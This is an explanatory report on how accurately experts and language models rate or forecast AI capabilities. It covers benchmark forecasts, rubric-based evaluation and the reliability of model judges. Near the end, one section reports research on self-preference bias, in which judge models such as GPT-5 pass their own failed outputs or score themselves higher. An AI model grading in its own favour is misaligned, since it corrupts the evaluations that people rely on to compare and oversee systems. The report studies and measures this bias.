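Staneva concludes that the two approaches gave similar results. Both groups of experts expected AI to do worse on harder questions. But the new experts were less confident in AI at every level of difficulty, and the gap grew from 5 points on easy questions to 11 on hard ones. On the hard questions, the core experts leaned towards "yes" and the new ones towards "no". The discussion, the choice of experts or chance could explain the difference.

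### Sixteen questions and one model

In 2023 the OECD commissioned AI researchers to test language models on PISA questions, including 16 of the science questions that the experts had rated. One of the models, GPT-3.5, came out in March 2022, before the experts gave their ratings. It solved 12 of the 16 questions, including all those at Levels 1 and 2.

If we count an average rating above 50% as a "yes", the results are as follows:

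| | GPT-3.5 solved it | GPT-3.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average above 50% | 11 | 2 |
| Experts' average below 50% | 1 | 2 |

The experts gave the one solved question in the bottom row an average of 47%, and the two failed questions in the top row 55% and 62%. All three averages were on the wrong side of 50% but fairly close to it, so the experts, to their credit, were never both confident and wrong.

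Sixteen questions are too few to support Staneva's conclusion that experts can correctly assess the state of the art, even though they are uncertain about many things. GPT-3.5 failed four of the questions, including two of the three for which the experts' averages were below 50%. Three questions picked at random would include at least two of the four failures about 14% of the time. If the experts' advantage over always answering "yes" is real and as large as it was here, showing it reliably would take roughly 280 questions.

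Always answering "yes" is also a weak baseline. A better one is how hard each question is for students, because GPT-3.5 also did worse on the harder questions. A teacher who knew nothing about AI might have predicted its results just as well as the experts did. To show that experts know something about AI in particular, the OECD would need questions that are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse.

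The experts were also judging what a team could achieve by adapting the best existing techniques, not how GPT-3.5 would perform. If GPT-3.5 solved a question, AI could do it, but a different or specially adapted system might have solved the questions GPT-3.5 failed. The ratings of 55% and 62% may therefore not have been errors. The clearest error is the 47%, which was slightly too low.

Even GPT-3.5's correct answers are uncertain evidence of its ability. The OECD took its questions from published examples, so some of the answers may have been in GPT-3.5's training data. The model could then have reproduced answers to questions it couldn't otherwise solve.

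### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts provide much more evidence. Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict AI's scores on particular benchmarks, then compared the predictions with the results. A forecast differs slightly from a rating, because someone can know exactly what AI can do now and still misjudge how fast it will improve. But the OECD's ratings were partly forecasts, since they covered systems that nobody had built yet.

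Early forecasts were far too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers made better forecasts in the second year of the forecasting contest, but superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) still underestimated progress.

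A larger tournament in 2022 had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that its participants assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
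| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a probability of 25% should happen a quarter of the time, so no single row proves that the experts were wrong. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four outcomes would happen, but this is too low because the outcomes weren't independent. One unexpectedly good generation of models could cause them all, so the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, much like related seed questions in Cooke's method.

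Across all 38 questions with known answers, including ones about energy and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. Any panel that rates AI should have to beat a similar formula.

Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the year-end results.

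| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

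Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low by 13 and 20 points, and one was too high by 7. The forecasters had some help because, around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to about 72%. They were also unusually optimistic about the pace of AI progress, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But that half predicted the benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected it later, so optimism alone doesn't explain the forecasters' accuracy.

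The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Judging by the reasons some forecasters gave, Epoch AI thinks one cause was that they focused on how hard the benchmark seemed instead of how fast scores were rising. Capability raters could easily make the same mistake, because a level descriptor shows them how demanding a level is but not how quickly AI is approaching it.

More conventional experts were still too cautious at the end of 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though one reader pointed out that this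 meant solving five of only 15 problems. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The forecast for 2026 was therefore too low, but it's hard to tell by how much.

The largest errors concerned mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered a similar question for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal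 Expert AI Panel*).

Todd, who made forecasts for LEAP himself, offers an explanation for his low forecasts. When a benchmark score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 2% to 4% is comparable to going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Forecasters who add only a few points will fall further behind each year. This is the problem of unequal steps again, since a percentage point on a benchmark need not represent the same amount of capability at every score.

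Some people expected faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress, and Todd estimates that the actual pace has been 70% to 90% of the scenario's. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that company valuations and AI's contribution to AI research were behind the scenario's schedule, but revenue was slightly ahead.

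Benchmarks can also contain errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced an update to address errors in 42% of the problems. The almost perfect forecast for 2025 predicted the score on the test before these corrections. Todd reports a FrontierMath score of 94% by September, but some of the rise from 40.7% may come from the corrections.

### Tests and practical work

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated when language models would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median forecast was after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched such a team within months of the survey.

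Forecasters erred in the other direction when predicting whether AI would help people do lab work. In a 2025 trial, 153 beginners spent eight weeks trying to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many beginners would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

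| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts. They also overestimated how well the group without language models would do, so part of their error was about beginners rather than AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. There were only 17 of them, so their exact median is uncertain. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it makes a success rate of 27% very unlikely.

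A similar gap exists in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares estimates based on this measure with data on real work at two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long. This is partly because METR times programmers with general skills, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. The rest of the gap suggests that real tasks are messier than test tasks.

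An expert who rates AI below its benchmark scores may still be up to date. The OECD's levels require AI to show a capability consistently and reliably, which is closer to what an employer needs than to what a benchmark measures. But the expert should say which kind of performance the rating refers to, since otherwise no result could show that the rating was wrong.

### How quickly a rating becomes obsolete

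An expert's rating can become outdated before anyone reads it. LEAP's survey in spring 2026 asked how long METR's time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a new model from Anthropic with a time horizon of 3.1 hours, about twice the earlier record and close to the forecast for December.

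It can also be hard to tell whether a forecast has already failed. In January, Cotra predicted that the time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model's actual time horizon might have been well below or far above 24 hours.

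How long a rating lasts depends on the speed of progress and the width of the levels. If a capability grows at a steady rate,

time spent at a level = doubling time × log2(top of the level / bottom of the level).

According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Suppose a capability doubles every six months and each level covers a fourfold range. AI would then spend 12 months at each level. The OECD published its levels seven months after the date they describe, November 2024. If AI was equally likely to be at any point within a level on that date, there was a 7 in 12 chance that it moved up before publication.

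Nobody knows how wide the OECD's levels are in these terms, though some probably cover far more than a fourfold range. With wider levels, ratings stay accurate for longer, but AI can also improve more without its rating changing.

Ratings that AI can do something stay accurate much longer than ratings that it can't. State-of-the-art systems in 2026 can almost certainly solve any type of problem that a system solved in 2024, but they may also solve types that no system could solve then. An organisation with little money for updates should therefore start by rechecking the abilities that its experts said AI lacked, especially those they thought AI was close to having.

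### Rating the tasks instead of the system

Experts can avoid much of this problem by rating how demanding a task is instead of how capable AI is, because a task's demands stay the same when a better model comes out. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents an evaluation method based on this idea. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author, also took part as an expert in the OECD's July 2022 study of occupational tasks.

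The method uses 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven concern cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves, because a model may solve a familiar task from memory, or fail at ten easy sums only because it had ten chances to make a mistake. A separate score records how easy it is to guess the answer.

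In a classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To predict where Sally will look for it, one must understand that she wrongly believes it is still in the basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might be level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, which took 289,944 ratings. At 30 seconds per rating, people would have needed about 2,400 hours, so the researchers used a language model to do the rating and checked its agreement with humans.

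Researchers then give a system the questions and plot its success rate at each level of demand. For example, a model might solve 95% of the questions at level 1 for logical reasoning, 90% at level 2, 70% at level 3 and 40% at level 4. Researchers often summarize such a curve by the level where success falls to 50%, which is about 3.7 here if we draw a straight line between levels 3 and 4. Repeating this for every rubric gives a profile of the system's abilities. No one has to form an opinion about the system, so an impressive demonstration can't influence the result.

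Researchers can also use a profile to predict how a system will do on a new task. Suppose a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands on the same scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the system is only at level 2. An average benchmark score could not show which ability was too low. For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a statistical model on the demand levels of past questions and whether the system solved them.

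In tests on 15 language models, the method predicted success on individual questions better than two alternatives that learned directly from the text of the questions. One used numerical representations of the text, and the other was a language model fine-tuned to make the predictions. The method's advantage was largest for tasks and benchmarks absent from the training data. This case matters most to a buyer, whose own tasks are rarely in any benchmark.

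The OECD could use the same rubrics to find out what its experts' ratings add. It could rate the demands of the PISA questions, predict a model's results from its profile, and compare those predictions with the experts' ratings. If the profile's predictions were more accurate, the experts would be unnecessary for questions of that kind.

The method infers ability from successes and failures, so it needs tasks that someone can score. A multiple-choice answer is much easier to score than a poem or a message to a bereaved user. Zhou and colleagues left out interactive and subjective evaluation and tested only language models, so their results don't cover a robot's dexterity. Raters could decide whether each poem or message succeeded, but with a strict panel the success rate would fall to 50% at a lower level of difficulty, and the same chatbot would appear less capable.

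## Can language models do the rating?

Language models can do much of the scoring of individual outputs against a written rubric, as long as people check a sample of the scores. They are less suited to judging the state of the art, because their knowledge of AI ends with their training data.

A language model used as a rater, called a language-model judge, receives a rubric and an output and returns a score. Its main attraction is its low price. Reliable scores for the 360 mental health answers would have required 31,680 ratings from psychiatrists. Sunkavalli collected 110,571 responses from language-model judges for about $460. At that price, every judge can score every target several times, so organisers don't have to plan which raters will share which targets.

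A language model scoring an output has both the output and the standard in its prompt, but a model asked what AI can do in general has to answer from its training data. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) advises against using model raters for tasks that need expertise beyond the training data, and for concepts whose validity experts dispute. Both warnings apply to rating AI's current level of creativity.

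### Asking a model what AI can do

The best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, nearly tripled in about a year. A model whose training data ended before that rise would still rate AI as bad at using computers. Someone could give it newer test results, but its rating would then depend on which results they chose. The OECD's vision team consulted ChatGPT only alongside experts and published research, which seems a sensible limit.

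In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) came close to asking models about the state of the art. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how much generative AI could help with each of 18,796 O*NET work tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. This took six hours and cost about $5. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated 3,666 of the same tasks.

Krippendorff's alpha between the two models was 0.65. Sonnet's ratings were 8.6 points higher on average, and removing that difference raised alpha to 0.71, just above the 0.70 that Espinal Maya treats as acceptable. The adjustment makes sense for ranking tasks by how much AI can help, but not for estimating how much it can help, because the 8.6 points are then part of the disagreement. On a typical task, the two models differed by 15.7 points.

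Haiku and Sonnet both come from Anthropic, so they may agree more than unrelated models would. On 114 tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also rated, its ratings correlated at only 0.41 with Haiku's and 0.31 with Sonnet's. The average rating was 51 from Haiku, 59 from Sonnet and 68 from GPT-4o-mini. How capable AI appears therefore depends heavily on which model does the rating, and the ratings alone can't show which model is most accurate.

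The rankings are more trustworthy than the levels. When Espinal Maya averaged Haiku's ratings by occupation, the averages correlated at 0.76 with an earlier measure based on human ratings. But the rankings also depend on how the question is worded. They correlated at only 0.45 between a question about how much AI could help and one about how much it would change a task's value.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

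Essay scoring is a better test of what judges do well, because the rubric is clear and people have scored the same essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis for an audit of 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen before collecting the data. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam, and 11 also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each essay three times.

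The judges differed widely in severity. On ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a range of 219 points. Yet every judge's scores had a similar correlation with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by its correlation would not reveal whether it was lenient or harsh.

Two trained people had scored each English essay, and their averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale. The highest and lowest averages among the eleven judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale. Eleven raters will cover a wider range than two, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times that of the trained raters.

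People can correct part of this by scoring a sample of essays themselves and subtracting the judge's average error. With a sample of 100 essays, the judges' typical error on ENEM fell from 191 points to 160. At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

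A correction for one rubric may not work for another. When the judges gave the ENEM essays a single overall score instead of five separate ones, some became much stricter and others much more lenient. A judge calibrated on the OECD's language scale would therefore need recalibrating for social interaction.

### Consistent scores and changing models

For nine of the 12 judges, one score per essay was enough to reach a dependability of 0.80, and the other three needed two. Dependability here measures only whether the same judge would give the same score again. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two trained people's scores. Averaging more scores from the same judge doesn't help, because its severity affects all of them.

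*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also distinguishes consistency from reliability. Two small models exactly repeated their own scores 97.3% and 92.3% of the time, but this doesn't show that people would agree with those scores.

A judge can also change when its maker replaces it with a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all five by more than chance would explain.

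| Change of model | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would see its pupils' average fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. The best protection is to have both versions score the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes reliably, but the 19-point change needed about 100.

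Storing the old scores is important because the old version may become unavailable. Access to Sonnet 4 ended during the audit, before it could score the English essays. An organisation that wants the same judge for years could use a model with downloadable weights and keep its own copy.

### Why the halo comparison reversed

Sunkavalli's registered comparison suggested that model judges had more residual halo than trained people. Residual halo is the correlation between scores on different traits that remains after accounting for an essay's quality and the rater's severity. It averaged 0.26 for the judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for the people on English essays. The traits also differed, so the gap may not be due to the raters alone.

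Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one statistical model to all the scores for each set of essays.

| | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of essays | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In either set, no language model judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. But adding the judges also raised the human raters' halo figures, because it changed the calibration, in which the statistical model estimates each essay's quality and each rater's severity.

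Suppose two people of average severity give an essay 5 for every trait, and 11 judges of average severity give it 3. If the model includes only the people, the expected mark is about 5, which matches the marks they gave. If it includes everyone, the expected mark is about (2 × 5 + 11 × 3) / 13 = 3.3. Both people are then 1.7 points above the expected mark on every trait, which looks like a halo effect. The judges are only 0.3 points below it, because they gave 11 of the 13 marks in the average.

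The joint calibration therefore probably favours the judges. A fairer test would estimate each essay's quality from a separate group of raters or give people and judges equal weight. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges running the check only after seeing the first result. The audit gives no good reason to think judges are worse than people in this respect, but it doesn't show that they are better.

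### Does the range of the scale matter?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models agree with people more on some scales than on others. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales. The paper then compared the students' average for each item with the models' average, using the ICC for absolute agreement.

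| Scale | ICC, people and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale did best, but its lead over 0–100 was 0.013, which is probably too small to matter with 150 items. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0–10 for open-ended answers and 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

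These results don't show that a scale should have few levels, because the study varied the range of the scale rather than the number of levels. Raters could use fractions, so a rater could give a middling score as 2.5 on one scale and 5 on another. The results also provide little evidence about scales with written descriptors, like the OECD's.

The type of task affected agreement between people and models more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC between people and models was 0.91 for comparing sentences and 0.86 for detecting toxic language, but 0.58 for summaries and 0.52 for open-ended answers. The ICC for open-ended answers may be low partly because the answers were similar in quality, since the average difference between people's and models' ratings was smaller there than for comparing sentences.

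But the people could still tell those answers apart. Their panel's reliability was 0.90 for open-ended answers, compared with 0.63 for the models' panel. The human panel's figure is higher partly because the panel was twice as large, but after adjusting for size with the Spearman–Brown formula, the estimated reliability is still about 0.43 for a single person and about 0.22 for a single model. Judging a broad capability is more like these tasks than like comparing two sentences, so the pooled figure of 0.853 is too optimistic for it.

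### Names, famous backers and the judge's own work

A judge model can learn a product's reputation from its training data, so names can influence its ratings as they influence people's. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one blog post on each of ten topics. All three models then rated the 30 posts and chose the best on each topic. They did this with no model names on the posts, with the true names, and with two sets of false names.

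Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time when no names were shown, 60% when the posts carried Claude's name, 54% when they carried ChatGPT's, and 18% when they carried Gemini's. The drop to 18% therefore came from Gemini's name in particular, not from the absence of Claude's. Across all the models, false names shifted these choices by up to 50 percentage points.

Ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved by at most 12 points out of 100. This is the more relevant figure for a rating scale, because a small change in quality ratings can change which post comes first. The exact sizes are uncertain with only ten topics, but there is no reason to show a judge the names.

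Camuffo and colleagues tested whether naming a famous backer affects how a language model compares business plans. The model compared the same two plans 20 times for each of three backers, with a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed "this model". Either famous name shifted the model's choice by about 13 percentage points compared with the unknown name. Because the test used only one pair of plans, it shows that such a sentence can affect the choice but not how large the effect usually is. A vendor's documents often mention its investors, so a buyer should remove those passages before a judge reads them.

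Hiding names doesn't stop judges from favouring their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used 12 models as both writers and judges. The judges saw no names and only had to decide whether an output met a particular criterion. On two of the three benchmarks, software could check the right answer. One had 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and the other had 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. The researchers measured self-preference as

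share of its own failures that a judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were statistically significant. For programming, GPT-5's ratio was 20. This is less serious than it sounds, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly and rarely passed any model's failures. One possible explanation other than bias is that better programmers make subtler mistakes, which are harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15.

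The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and criteria that are often subjective. No correct answers were available, so the researchers compared each judge with the majority vote of five models. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and the small model Gemma 3 4B almost 11. Two Llama models were less likely to wrongly pass their own outputs than other models' outputs, so self-preference isn't universal.

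A difference of four points could easily decide which of two leading models comes first. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a company whose products aren't being rated. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of judges from several companies reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Neither precaution works when the target is the state of the art, because a model that rates AI in general is partly rating itself.

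### Why ten judges are not ten independent raters

A panel of judges has the same weakness as a panel of people who all admire good prose, which is that averaging can't remove an error they share. If we know the correct answers, we can measure how often judges make the same mistakes and estimate how many independent raters they are worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between their errors).

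*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, on picking the better answer in each of 1,133 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten judges were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1 / 0.206 = 4.9.

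More accurate judges can share more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. Accuracy therefore matters more than independence when choosing a panel, but because their errors overlap, unanimous agreement among these three is not much stronger evidence than one judge's judgment.

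Shared training data is a plausible cause of these shared errors. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and companies refine them in similar ways, so they may pick up the same misconceptions. Hossain and colleagues did not establish the cause. On their main set of questions, judges from the same model family shared no more errors than judges from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), however, found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt.

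*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven model families as judges on questions about how two sentences relate, which 100 people had also answered. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They agreed unanimously on 319 questions, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Unanimous answers from independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. By the same measure, human raters were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, depending on the set of questions. That comparison may favour people, because the correct answer was whatever the majority of the 100 people chose.

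All the models on a panel can miss the same errors. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked labels that other models had produced, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels. A person who can spot some of these errors would add more to such a panel than a fifteenth model.

Ignoring shared errors can also create false confidence in a comparison of two systems. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs from one part of their data and tested whether one set of answers was better than the other. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they counted every judge's vote as a separate observation, but in 52% when they counted each pair only once.

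### Validating a judge without known correct ratings

All these error rates depend on knowing the right answer, or at least accepting a majority vote as right. But for a capability such as social interaction, several levels may be reasonable. Researchers usually ask people to choose one rating for each output, treat the most common one as correct and pick the judge that matches it most often. Guerdan and colleagues show that this can select the wrong judge. They propose letting both people and judges mark every reasonable rating, then comparing how often the two groups accept each one.

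Suppose ten experts and two judges rate a chatbot's reply to a grieving user:

| | Accept level 3 | Accept level 4 | Choice if allowed only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten experts | 90% | 80% | Level 3 (six experts), level 4 (four experts) |
| Judge A | 100% | 0% | Level 3 |
| Judge B | 100% | 100% | Level 4 |

Most experts accept both levels, as Judge B does, but the usual method marks Judge A right and Judge B wrong. The average squared difference from the experts' acceptance rates is (0.1² + 0.8²) / 2 = 0.325 for Judge A and (0.1² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.025 for Judge B, so Judge B matches the experts' views much more closely.

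The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual way of choosing judges picked ones that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing all the acceptable ratings. In the earlier version's simulations, collecting three human ratings per item instead of one led to much better choices of judge. But one rating per item worked about as well as three if the response options let people indicate that more than one answer was reasonable.

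This method tests whether a judge can stand in for a particular group of people, but not whether those people are right. If the experts overrate fluent chatbots, the best-matching judge will too. Researchers can partly check for this by planting flaws in answers. Even if nobody knows whether a medical answer deserves a 3 or a 4, replacing the correct dose with a dangerous one makes it worse, so a judge fails the test if its accuracy score doesn't fall.

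Judges can also contradict themselves, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that such contradictions were far more common for individual documents than the overall averages suggested. It also calculated a range likely to contain the correct rating for each score. Judges made larger errors where this range was wider, so an organisation could use its width to decide which outputs to send to people.

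In that study, reliability depended more on the criterion than on the choice of judge. All four models reliably judged coherence and relevance, but none was reliable on fluency or consistency. A judge therefore needs a separate check for each trait it will score.
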